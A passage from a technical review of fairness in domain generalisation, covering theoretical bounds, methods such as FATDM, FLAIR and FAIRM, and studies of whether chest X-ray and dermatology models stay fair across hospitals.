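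The distance from the target compares its inputs X with those of the most similar source. The spread compares the representations Z of the two sources that differ most. Each is a sum of four Jensen-Shannon distances, one for each combination of label and group. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this distance is

d_JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) )

It is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap at all.

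The bound holds because √2 × d_JS is at least as large as the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P − Q|, which is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. For example, if a shadow appears on 50% of X-rays in one domain and 60% in another, the total variation distance is 0.100 and √2 × d_JS is 0.101. If the target differed from its nearest source by this much in all four combinations of label and group, the bound would increase by 0.40.

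A developer can lower the source gap with a fairness penalty and the spread with domain alignment. Training cannot change the distance to the target, because that distance depends on the raw inputs of an unseen domain. This part of the bound can be too pessimistic, since an encoder may discard whatever makes the target different. Pham and colleagues account for this in their bound on accuracy by including how sharply the encoder responds to changes in its input. However, limiting that response during training was slow and did not improve their models.

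### When the target is a mixture of the sources

Fairness carries over perfectly when the target is a mixture of the source domains, in any proportions, and Z has the same distribution in every source among people with the same label and group. Pham and colleagues prove that the equalised odds gap in the target then equals the gap in each source. This is because, within each label and group, the target's distribution of Z is a weighted average of the sources' distributions, which are all the same.

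The earlier pair of scanners gives a small example, limited here to patients who have the disease. One source hospital uses an old scanner, and 90% of its patients are in group 0, while the other uses a new scanner, and 90% are in group 1. The target takes equal numbers of patients from both. The table gives detection rates for group 0 and then group 1 under three possible models.

| Model | Old-scanner hospital | New-scanner hospital | Target | Target gap |
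|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair in each source, but Z differs between sources | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Same Z in both sources, but unfair | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Same Z in both sources, and fair | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 |

The first model, described earlier, was fair on each scanner but unfair overall, so separating Z from the sensitive attribute within each source is not enough, even when the target contains nothing new. The second model shows that domain alignment carries any gap in the sources over to the target, so a developer needs both separation and alignment.

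The theorem would not cover a target with images from a third scanner, and as in any domain shift, the source images would not reveal unfairness there. Mixing domains is also much more restrictive than averaging their characteristics. A hospital whose patients are all about 50 is not a mixture of one with 30-year-olds and one with 70-year-olds, and a set of images rotated by 30 degrees is not a mixture of sets rotated by 15 and 45 degrees.

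The theorem also does not guarantee a useful model. As the proof notes, an encoder that outputs random noise satisfies its condition.

### Why overall alignment raises the error

Many earlier methods for unseen domains make the overall distribution of Z the same in every source, without regard to the label. Pham and colleagues argue against this with a lower bound on error. If the label distributions of the source and target are further apart than their distributions of Z, then

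average source error + target error ≥ (1/8) × average over sources of (d_JS for labels − d_JS for Z)⁴

This version of the bound is for a yes-or-no label, with every mistake counted as 1. It is correct but extremely weak. Suppose the base rate is 0.5 in a single source and 0.2 in the target, and Z has the same distribution in both. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two label distributions is 0.225, so the bound guarantees only that the source and target error rates add up to at least 0.0003.

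The argument used to calculate the accuracy lost to demographic parity yields 0.3 here, because identical distributions of Z force the classifier to select the same share of people in both domains. When base rates differ, overall alignment therefore reduces accuracy much more than the theorem suggests. Both results concern accuracy. For fairness, the upper bound requires alignment within each combination of label and group, as Schumann and colleagues' bound does for equalised odds.

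### Translating images between domains

Pham and colleagues' method, FATDM (Fairness and Accuracy Transfer by Density Matching), aligns the sources in two stages to avoid training an encoder against adversaries. The obvious alternative, using adversaries that try to recognise the domain from Z, would need one adversary for each label to preserve accuracy and one for each combination of label and group to preserve fairness. With two labels and two groups, that makes six adversaries, and training becomes less stable as the number grows.

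1. Two image translators learn to turn an image from one source domain into a plausible image from another. One keeps the label the same, and the other keeps both label and group the same. For example, the second might take the X-ray of a 50-year-old woman with an enlarged heart and produce one that looks like a 70-year-old woman with the same condition.
2. The encoder learns to give the original image and its two translations the same representation. The loss adds the squared differences between these representations to the task loss and a fairness penalty.

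The idea resembles An and colleagues' consistency training, except that the program learns the alterations from the source domains rather than having people choose them. Pham and colleagues prove that if the translations match the other domain's distribution exactly, making the representations agree also aligns the domains. In practice, the translators only approximate this match. They can also match the distribution of images while changing medically important details, for instance by turning mild cases into severe ones and vice versa. The encoder would then learn to ignore severity.

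### Tests on chest X-rays

The experiments used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. In the first task, the label was an enlarged heart, the sensitive attribute was sex, and the domains were four age bands. In the second, the label was oedema, the sensitive attribute was age, and the researchers created five domains by rotating the images by 0 to 60 degrees. They held out each domain in turn and trained on the others.

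Pham and colleagues varied the weight of each method's fairness penalty from 0 to 10, plotted error against unfairness in the held-out domain, and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. Because they rescaled error and unfairness to run from 0 to 1, the areas below rank the methods but do not show how large the gaps were.

| Method | Enlarged heart, domains by age | Oedema, domains by rotation |
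|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Overall alignment (DANN) | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Alignment within each label (CDANN) | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| FATDM | 0.09 | 0.06 |

When the domains were age bands, both kinds of adversarial alignment did worse than no alignment. Pham and colleagues explain that age is related to both disease and sex in these data, so aligning the domains within each label does not align them within each combination of label and group.

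FATDM's advantage depends on how one measures error and unfairness. These areas are based on ranking error (1 minus the AUC) and the difference between the groups' average scores. When error is measured by cross-entropy, the areas for the enlarged-heart task were 0.22 for FATDM and 0.29 without alignment. When unfairness is measured by comparing the whole distribution of scores, the areas for oedema were 0.27 for FATDM and 0.43 without alignment.

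More source domains did not always help. In the oedema task, with the total amount of training data held constant, results were best with two sources and worst with three, both with FATDM and without alignment. Pham and colleagues suggest that an extra source may bring the target closer to one of the sources but make it harder to align them all. Another possible reason is that the held-out images were rotated by at most 30 degrees with two sources, but by up to 60 with four.

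### A bound based on mutual information

In *Fair Domain Generalization*, Lian and colleagues criticise this earlier theory because the number of distributions to align grows with the number of labels, groups and domains, and because the fairness theorem covers only two labels and two groups. They also object that the theorem compares only the groups' average scores, which can match even when the score distributions differ. This matters if a user later applies a threshold to the scores, but not for finished yes-or-no predictions, where equal averages already mean equal distributions.

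Their own bound replaces the distances between pairs of sources with the conditional mutual information I(A; Ŷ | Y, D), which measures how much the prediction reveals about the group, on average, among people with the same label and source domain D. The gap is the total variation distance between two groups' predictions, averaged over labels and pairs of groups, so it runs from 0 to 1.

target gap ≤ [√(2 I(A; Ŷ | Y, D)) + √(2 I(D; Ŷ | Y, A))] / (k × p) + (2/k) × Σ TV(X in target, X in sources)

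Here k is the number of combinations of label and group, and p is the share of the rarest one. The mutual information between Ŷ and A is zero when equalised odds holds in every source, and that between Ŷ and D is zero when predictions for each combination of label and group have the same distribution in every source. The sum of total variation distances again compares the unseen target with the sources, and training cannot change it.

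This bound handles any number of labels and groups, but rare combinations make it loose. With four equally common combinations, I(A; Ŷ | Y, D) must be below 0.005 to keep its contribution to the bound below 0.10. If the rarest combination makes up 5% of the data, the limit drops to 0.0002.

The theorem is also false as stated when group and domain are closely linked. Suppose two source hospitals are the same size, 99% of the patients at one are in group 0, and 99% of the patients at the other are in group 1. Half of each group has the disease, and the classifier flags everyone in group 1. Its gap is 1, the largest possible, in both hospitals and in any target where patients of each label and group are the same as in the sources. Yet the bound for such a target is 0.33. Within one hospital, the prediction carries little information about the group because nearly everyone belongs to the same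 one, so I(A; Ŷ | Y, D) is only 0.056. The group determines the prediction, so once the group is known, the prediction carries no information about the hospital. Replacing p with the smallest share of any combination within a single domain repairs the theorem, but raises the bound in this example to about 17.

### From the bound to two penalties

The training method avoids this problem because it penalises slightly different quantities. The chain rule for mutual information splits what a prediction reveals about domain and group together in two ways:

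I(D, A; Ŷ | Y) = I(D; Ŷ | Y) + I(A; Ŷ | Y, D)

I(D, A; Ŷ | Y) = I(A; Ŷ | Y) + I(D; Ŷ | Y, A)

Lian and colleagues penalise only the two quantities on the right of the first line. If both are zero, every quantity in the second line is too, so the predictions satisfy equalised odds in the pooled sources and have the same distribution in every source, given label and group. In effect, the method treats each combination of domain and group as a separate group and requires equalised odds across all of them. In the example with two hospitals, I(D; Ŷ | Y) is 0.64, so the program would penalise the classifier heavily.

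To apply this to the representation, the program first trains two extra encoders, one to recognise the domain and one to recognise the group, and freezes them. Their internal features, Z_D and Z_A, then stand in for the bare domain and group labels in the training loss:

(1 − λ) × task loss + λ × dCor(Z_A, Z | Y, D) + γ × dCor(Z_D, Z | Y)

Here dCor is distance correlation. For the group, it is computed within each combination of label and source domain, and for the domain, within each label. The two extra encoders are needed only during training.

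### Each penalty alone and both together

Lian and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with unseen target domains:

- CelebA, with hair colour as the label, four groups by gender and age, and hairstyles as domains. The target was people with a fringe.
- AffectNet, a collection of faces with seven facial expressions as labels, four racial groups, and age bands as domains. The models trained on adults aged 30 and over, and the target was children under 10.
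- Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with three levels of toxicity as labels. The groups were comments that mention men, women or transgender people, and the domains were kinds of abuse. The target was identity attacks.

Each cell gives accuracy and then the equalised odds gap in the target, both in per cent.

| Training | CelebA | AffectNet | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.8, 14.2 | 62.8, 15.0 | 82.4, 17.8 |
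| Fairness penalty only | 79.4, 13.8 | 59.4, 14.8 | 81.4, 15.5 |
| Domain penalty only | 89.6, 13.5 | 69.8, 15.2 | 87.4, 18.8 |
| Both penalties | 88.7, 8.2 | 68.9, 8.4 | 86.3, 9.7 |
| Both, with bare domain and group labels | 84.3, 11.8 | 64.5, 10.8 | 84.6, 12.4 |
| FATDM | 85.4, 10.9 | 65.6, 9.8 | 85.7, 12.3 |

On CelebA, the fairness penalty alone reduced the gap by 0.4 points and the domain penalty alone by 0.7, but together they reduced it by 6.0. The other datasets showed a similar pattern. This agrees with the mixture example, where a model needed both fairness in each source and the same Z across sources. It is also some of the most direct evidence that separating a representation from the sensitive attribute in the source data is rarely enough by itself.

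However, Lian and colleagues do not report gaps for the source domains, so the table does not show whether the fairness penalty worked in those domains but failed to carry over, or had little effect in the first place.

The researchers also used the target to choose λ. For each method with an adjustable fairness penalty, they tested a range of settings on the target and reported the one closest to perfect accuracy and fairness. A developer without target data could not do this. This probably favours these methods over plain training, but it does not explain why combining the penalties helped, because the method with only the fairness penalty was tuned the same way.

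### Which measure of dependence works best?

Lian and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing distance correlation with either HSIC, the kernel measure, or MINE, the neural estimate of mutual information. The table gives the equalised odds gap and its spread over three runs.

| Measure | CelebA | AffectNet | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 8.4 ± 0.8 | 9.7 ± 1.4 |
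| HSIC | 8.4 ± 0.6 | 8.6 ± 1.4 | 10.2 ± 0.5 |
| MINE | 13.8 ± 0.5 | 14.4 ± 0.7 | 15.7 ± 0.6 |

On every dataset, the difference in fairness between distance correlation and HSIC was smaller than the spread across three runs, so these results cannot show which is fairer. Distance correlation was one to two points more accurate. With MINE, the fairness gap on CelebA was the same as with the fairness penalty alone, and accuracy was 78.9%, lower than with plain training, so the domain penalty seems to have had little benefit.

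The batches were very small for measures of this kind. On Jigsaw, a batch of 8 comments had to cover six combinations of label and source domain, an average of 1.3 comments each. Distance correlation is always 1 when calculated from only two cases. Batches averaged about five images per combination on CelebA and three on AffectNet. The penalty worked surprisingly well given so few cases, and larger batches might change the ranking of the measures.

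### How new were the unseen domains?

In both studies, the researchers made the domains by dividing or altering a single collection. The X-rays of younger and older patients came from the same hospital, and the fringes and wavy hair in CelebA belonged to the same population of celebrities. The procedures for collecting and labelling the data also stayed the same throughout. Moving from adults' faces to children's is a substantial change, but it differs in kind from moving to another institution.

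Neither study measured the distance between the target and source domains, which is the part of each bound that training cannot change. A developer cannot measure this distance in advance, but researchers with a held-out domain can. They could train a classifier to tell target from source examples within each label and group, as with Schumann and colleagues' bound. If the classifier were right 95% of the time on equal numbers of target and source examples, the total variation distance would be at least 0.90.

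A classifier could probably tell children under 10 from adults over 30 about that well. Lian and colleagues' bound would then be at least 1.8 on AffectNet, although the gap cannot exceed 1. For images rotated by clearly different angles, the Jensen-Shannon distances are close to their maximum, and Pham and colleagues' bound would be about 4.7 for a gap that cannot exceed 2. The theory helps in choosing penalties, but it does not explain why the resulting models did well in these tests. They probably did well because the features that changed in the target had also varied among the sources.

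Two further experiments on AffectNet varied the domains. The method's gap was 8.8, 8.4 and 8.1 when the adults were divided into two, three and five age bands, respectively. These differences are within the spread between runs, and using more bands adds no new people. When the target was people over 70, the gap was 6.0, compared with 7.5 for FATDM.

### Separating content from style

*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents FLAIR, a method that addresses demographic parity in unseen domains. It assumes that each input combines content, which determines the label, with a style specific to its domain. One encoder extracts the content, another extracts the style, and a decoder combines the content of one image with the style of another. The separation has worked if the result looks like a real image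 from the domain that supplied the style. FATDM also translates images between domains, but it uses the translated images to train an encoder, whereas FLAIR builds the separation into the encoder itself.

For fairness, FLAIR summarises each group's content with a few typical points (prototypes) and represents each person as a weighted average of them. A penalty pushes the average weight on each prototype to be equal across groups. If group 0 has average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three prototypes and group 1 has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4. But each group has its own prototypes, which can lie in different places, so equal weights alone do not make Z independent of A. FLAIR also requires each person's group when the model is in use, which the other two methods do not.

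Li and colleagues held out each domain in turn and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the demographic parity gap.

| Data, label and domains | Plain training | FATDM | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits: high or low digit, by rotation | 0.221 | 0.165 | 0.157 |
| New York police stops: whether police frisked the person, by borough | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| Faces: over 60 or not, by race | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

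FLAIR was slightly fairer than FATDM on average, but results for individual domains typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs. Compared with plain training, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 91.9% on the digits and from 62.6% to 60.7% on the police stops. It rose from 94.1% to 97.1% on the faces. However, only about 4% of people in that dataset are over 60, so a model that never predicted "over 60" would be about 96% accurate with no parity gap.

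The police data are the most realistic of the three, because each borough is a separate place with its own population. When Li and colleagues stopped separating content from style and kept only the fairness component, the model was not reliably fairer in unseen domains. The separate penalties on CelebA showed the same pattern.

### Keeping only features that behave the same everywhere

The mixture theorem limits what the target can be, whereas *FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) limits which features the model may use. The method discards any representation whose average size or relationship with the label differs between training environments, then chooses the most accurate predictor from what remains. Suppose the task is to recognise blonde hair in photographs. If the average product of a gender-related feature and the label is 0.40 in one environment and 0.10 in another, the method discards that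 feature. It keeps a hair-related feature if that average product is 0.30 in both environments and the feature's average square is also the same in both.

Li and Zhang need a diversity condition to guarantee that this also works in unseen environments. Any representation that behaves differently in some environment must already behave differently among the training environments. A third scanner could violate this condition too, if it changed a feature that the first two scanners record identically. A developer cannot check the condition without data from the unseen environments.

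The method is also designed for a different kind of fairness, multi-calibration. Among people given a predicted probability of 0.7, about 70% should have a positive label in every environment, and the environments can be groups defined by a sensitive attribute. When base rates differ, a multi-calibrated model can still violate equalised odds. For example, if a model gives everyone their group's base rate, 0.6 or 0.3, as a predicted probability, it is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Li and Zhang tested the method on artificial data and handwritten digits, so its fairness for groups of people remains untested.

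The sensitive attribute that needs protection in an unseen domain may also differ from the one the developer chose. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains*, observe that earlier methods assume the same sensitive attribute in every domain, including the unseen one. A penalty that separates the representation Z from sex in every source domain does not guarantee fairness across race in the target domain.

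## Does fairness carry over between hospitals?

Pham and colleagues' X-rays all came from one Boston hospital, but moving to another hospital can change the patients, equipment and labelling at once. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on X-rays from the same Boston hospital and measured the models' fairness on five collections from elsewhere.

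| Collection | Place | Images | Aged 80 or over | "No finding" | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (source) | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | – | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 41.2% | 0.7% |

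Each model predicted one of four labels: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or "no finding". Yang and colleagues measured fairness by underdiagnosis, the error of calling an ill patient healthy. For the three diseases, the fairness gap is the difference between two groups' false negative rates. For "no finding", it is the difference in false positive rates, because a positive prediction means the patient is healthy. Both are forms of equal opportunity. The researchers compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 or over, women with men, Black patients with white patients, and Black women with white men.

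Four labels and four attributes make 16 pairs. For each pair, the researchers trained 216 models, using six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random seeds per setting, for a total of 3,456 models. One method was ordinary training, two reweighted the data by group, and one averaged the model's weights over the course of training. The other two, DANN and CDANN, used an adversary to remove group information from the representation. Pham and colleagues had used these two methods to align domains.

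### Removing group information at the source hospital

With ordinary training, the fairness gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Yang and colleagues used a logistic regression probe to measure how much each model encoded about the sensitive attribute. Models that encoded more tended to be less fair. The correlation between the probe's AUC and the fairness gap was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for an enlarged heart and age, 0.71 for fluid and race, and 0.59 for a collapsed lung and sex.

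These correlations do not prove that the models used group information to make their predictions. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) that if a disease is more common or looks different in one group, a representation containing only features of the disease can still reveal the group.

Removal worked well within the Boston data. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients, which DANN and one of the reweighting methods closed with similar AUCs. Results were similar for 6,800 eye images, where ordinary training had left a 43-point gap between age groups in detecting retinopathy. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps were below 2 points to begin with.

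### Fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then tested the chest X-ray models on the other collections. For all 16 pairs of label and attribute, models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. In five pairs, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more pairs, the correlation was positive but below 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

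A correlation of 0.98 means only that the models stay in much the same order at the new hospital, so it doesn't guarantee fairness there. If every model's gap grew by 10 points, the correlation would be 1, but a model with no gap in Boston would have a 10-point gap at the new hospital.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers merged the five external collections into one, except where they state otherwise. Based on the table and the paper's age distributions, NIH supplies about 39% of the merged images of people aged 18 to 40 but about 1% of those aged 80 or over. A model that missed disease more often at NIH than elsewhere would therefore show an age gap in the merged data, even if it missed disease equally often in young and old at every hospital. This is the same effect as the unequal use of two scanners. Merging cannot explain the results for race, because CheXpert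 is the only external collection that records race, but this also means those results describe a single hospital.

The thresholds may also have affected the external gaps. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset to get the best F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. If they did this for the external datasets too, a hospital would need its own labelled cases to obtain the same error rates.

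To explain a change in fairness, Yang and colleagues split the gap at the new hospital into the gap at the original hospital and the change in each group's error rate. Schumann and colleagues' bound rests on the same identity. In one case, Yang and colleagues trained a model at Stanford to predict "no finding" and tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Almost all of the gap in Boston arose because the move raised the rate more for women than for men. A fairness penalty at Stanford could not have done much about this, because there was almost no gap there to remove.

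### Testing what has changed

Yang and colleagues measured the consequences of moving a model to a new domain, whereas Schrouff and colleagues developed tests to find which parts of the data had changed. Schrouff's group starts with a diagram of which variables affect which others. In the diagram for the dermatology model, age and sex affect which skin condition a patient has, and all three affect the photographs. They then test whether each variable's distribution differs between the domains after accounting for its causes.

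Suppose a condition affects 10% of younger and 30% of older patients in both countries. If 80% of patients in the source and 40% in the target are younger, it affects 14% of all patients in the source and 22% in the target. This difference is entirely due to age. To remove it, the test gives more weight to patients whose age and sex are rare in their own domain. With equal weight on the two age groups, the rate is 20% in both domains, so there is no sign of a separate change in the disease.

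The weights come from a classifier trained to tell source patients from target patients, and a t-test compares the weighted averages. Photographs have too many dimensions for this, so Schrouff and colleagues first reduce them to the output of a model trained to predict the condition. When they compared the source data with itself, the test gave a false positive between 2% and 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

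The patients' median age was 40 in the United States and 44 in Colombia, and 3 of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency after adjusting for age and sex. The number of photographs per patient also differed. For example, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, had a median of five photographs each in Colombia and three in the United States.

The changes were larger in a second target dataset of 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. There, 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. The true condition was among the model's top three choices for 87.5% of patients under 30 but only 66.2% of those aged 65 or over, a gap of 21 points compared with about 1 point in the source.

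A different mix of diseases cannot fully explain this. Among patients with seborrhoeic keratosis alone, the largest difference between age groups was 4 points in the source data and 32 in the Australian data. In the Australian data, the model did better on older patients with this condition, the opposite of the overall age gap. However, the source data had few test cases for this comparison.

Fairness can carry over between hospitals for one attribute but not for another. The largest accuracy difference between skin types was 6 points in the source and 5.5 in Colombia, even though the distribution of skin types had changed significantly. The evidence is weak for people with the darkest skin, because the source test data included only 53 of them.

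The second case, in intensive care, compares units of one hospital. The tests found changes between the general and cardiac units in age and sex, in 5 of 30 existing illnesses, and in treatments. They found no evidence of a further change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in length of stay. But a classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart 87% of the time from patients' characteristics and treatments. With so few comparable patients, the test could easily have missed a real change.

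The size of the gap can also hide a change in who is affected. The largest accuracy difference between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit. But accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 rose from 78.8% in the general units to 83.2% in the cardiac units, while for those aged 65 or over it rose only from 76.6% to 77.2%. Schrouff and colleagues' correction for equalised odds, which had widened the odds gap in the cardiac units, also widened the accuracy gap between age groups there to 11.4 points, while narrowing it to 0.8 points in the general units.

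### Why several changes at once defeat the remedies

Most remedies protect against one kind of change and assume that the rest of the data stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan's correction for new base rates, for example, goes wrong if a new scanner has also changed the images. Another remedy restricts the model to inputs that are stable, but in the intensive care case this would leave no inputs, and the model would have to make the same prediction for everyone.

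Domain alignment could in principle handle several changes at once if training aligned every combination of group and label separately. With four age groups, two sexes and 27 conditions, the dermatology model would have 216 combinations in each domain, so a batch of 64 cases would leave most of them empty. Schrouff and colleagues expect this approach to become impractical quickly.

More varied training data did not solve the problem either. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian cases to the American ones, trained a new model and tested it in Colombia. The accuracy of its top choice still differed by 11.4 points between age groups, compared with 11.5 for the model trained only on American cases. The combined training data still differed from the Colombian data, but in different ways. For instance, tests now found a difference in the frequency of cancer-related conditions, which they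 had not found with the American data alone.

### Choosing the model that encodes least

A developer still has to choose a model using source data, even if the source gap is a poor guide and no remedy covers every change. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice. They first discarded models with an AUC more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to select, from the rest, the model with the best value on one source measure, such as the smallest fairness gap. Finally, they compared each selected model's external fairness gap with that of the fairest model that could have been chosen with full knowledge of the external data.

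On average, selecting the model with the least information about the sensitive attribute, whether measured by the probe's accuracy or AUC, led to smaller external gaps than selecting the model with the smallest source gap. In a separate comparison of the models with the smallest source gap from each training method, DANN's models had the smallest external gaps on average.

This is the best evidence from real hospitals that separating a representation from the sensitive attribute helps fairness carry over. It is compatible with the poor correlation between fairness at the source hospital and fairness at external ones, because a small gap at the source can have two very different causes. In an invented example, older patients' images are harder to read, which raises their false negative rate by 3 points. Model A has also learned to detect age and to predict disease more often in older patients,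 which lowers the rate by 3 points, so its gap is zero. Model B ignores age and has a gap of 3 points. At another hospital, signs of age are clearer in the images, and model A's use of age lowers older patients' rate by 10 points. Its gap is now 7 points in the opposite direction, while model B's is still 3. Someone choosing the model with the smaller source gap would therefore pick model A, even though a probe for age would show that model B's representation is better separated from age.

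Chance may also play a part, since the smallest of many measured gaps is likely to be small partly by luck. This is especially so because each gap depends only on the patients in two groups who have the disease (or, for "no finding", who are ill). A probe can use every patient in the groups it predicts, so its results should be more stable. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The paper's P values make the advantage of low encoding look more certain than it is. The comparison covers 42 combinations of external dataset, label and attribute, and the P value for probe accuracy against the smallest source gap is about 10⁻⁹³. A rank test comparing two sets of 42 results cannot give a P value below about 10⁻²⁴, even if every result in one set is better than every result in the other. The test must therefore have used the 1,000 random resamples that the researchers drew from the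 results. Drawing more resamples would lower the P value further without adding evidence about hospitals.

The 42 combinations are also far from independent, since CheXpert accounts for 16 of them, including all eight that involve race. Others depend on very few patients. VinDr has about 45 images of a collapsed lung, of which perhaps two or three come from patients aged 80 or over, so a single missed case in that age group could change the gap between age groups by more than 30 points.

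Parikh and colleagues interpret the success of adversarial methods differently. In their experiments, no method removed group information completely. They suggest that earlier studies found benefits because partial removal mildly constrained the model. If so, the low-encoding models that did well in Yang and colleagues' comparison would support weakening the link between the representation and the attribute, but not trying to eliminate it. Yang and colleagues' results cannot settle this, because their linear probe could miss some of the information.

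### What removal costs in medicine

In Yang and colleagues' models, smaller fairness gaps often came with worse results on other measures. For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Models with smaller fairness gaps also had lower average precision and F1 scores, both for "no finding" and for fluid around the lungs.

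The conflict with calibration follows from unequal base rates. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is twice as common in patients with fluid as in those without it, in both groups. If 40% of one group have fluid, a patient in that group whose X-ray shows the shadow has a 57% chance of having fluid. If 10% of the other group have fluid, the chance is 18%. A model that uses only the shadow has to give both patients the same probability, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

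Parikh and colleagues used chest X-rays from Stanford to measure what is lost by separating representations from sensitive attributes. They removed half of the women with each disease from the data to widen the difference in base rates between women and men, then made the representation as independent of sex as they could, either overall or within each label. Predictive value here means the share of positive predictions that are correct.

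| Disease and training | AUC | Probe's AUC for sex | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Gap in predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema: ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Oedema: independent overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Oedema: independent within each label | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Enlarged heart: ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
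| Enlarged heart: independent overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Enlarged heart: independent within each label | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The models ranked patients almost as well as before, and the gaps in error rates fell. But the gap in predictive value grew by more than half in every case, so a positive result became a less reliable sign of disease for one sex than for the other. A clinician who reads only the model's output would not know this. Independence within each label did better than overall independence on both equalised odds and predictive value. All these results come from test data with the same altered base rates, so they give no information about other hospitals.

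Independence within each label can also hide how ill patients are. If one group tends to come to hospital later in a disease, its positive cases are more severe on average. To give both groups the same distribution of Z, the encoder has to represent a severe case in that group like a milder case in the other. Parikh and colleagues warn that the same representation then corresponds to different severities in the two groups.

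Some clinicians and researchers object to separating representations from sensitive attributes, because age and sex can be medically relevant. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly affects risk. They suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true effect on the disease. Race is harder to judge because it may affect disease only indirectly, such as through income, and these links can vary between places and over time.

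*Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* takes this objection further and gives the patient's age and sex to a model that reads electrocardiograms. In its comparison of fairness methods, adversarial removal had the lowest F1 score, 0.813, which the paper attributes to the loss of useful physiological signals. The comparison is not neutral, because the paper proposes a rival method, but the explanation agrees with Makar and D'Amour's point that heart conditions look different in children and adults.

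### Vision-language models and other recent tests

Many newer medical models learn from X-rays and their accompanying reports, without labels for individual diseases. To diagnose a patient, such a model compares the X-ray with sentences like "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one of these models, CheXzero, which was trained on images and reports from the Boston hospital. They measured its fairness there and on four external collections.

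In Boston, CheXzero wrongly classified women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients, and the disparities persisted on external data. In Alicante, the researchers examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. False negative rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of these findings, and they differed by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some of these figures are based on very few people. The largest age gap, 100 points, was for breathing tubes in the neck, which appeared in only 163 images across all ages.

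On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero detected three conditions at least about as accurately as three radiologists, but its gaps between patient groups were significantly larger than theirs. A probe on its representation also identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists who tried to judge race from the images did little better than chance.

CheXzero and a conventional model trained on labels had nearly the same AUC for "no finding" in Boston, 0.85 and 0.84 respectively. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps on the Boston test data, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on the external collections. A hospital elsewhere that relied on the Boston results would have chosen the less fair model. This agrees with the earlier finding that source fairness is a poor guide to fairness elsewhere, though the comparison covers only two models, and neither was trained with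 a penalty for encoding group information.

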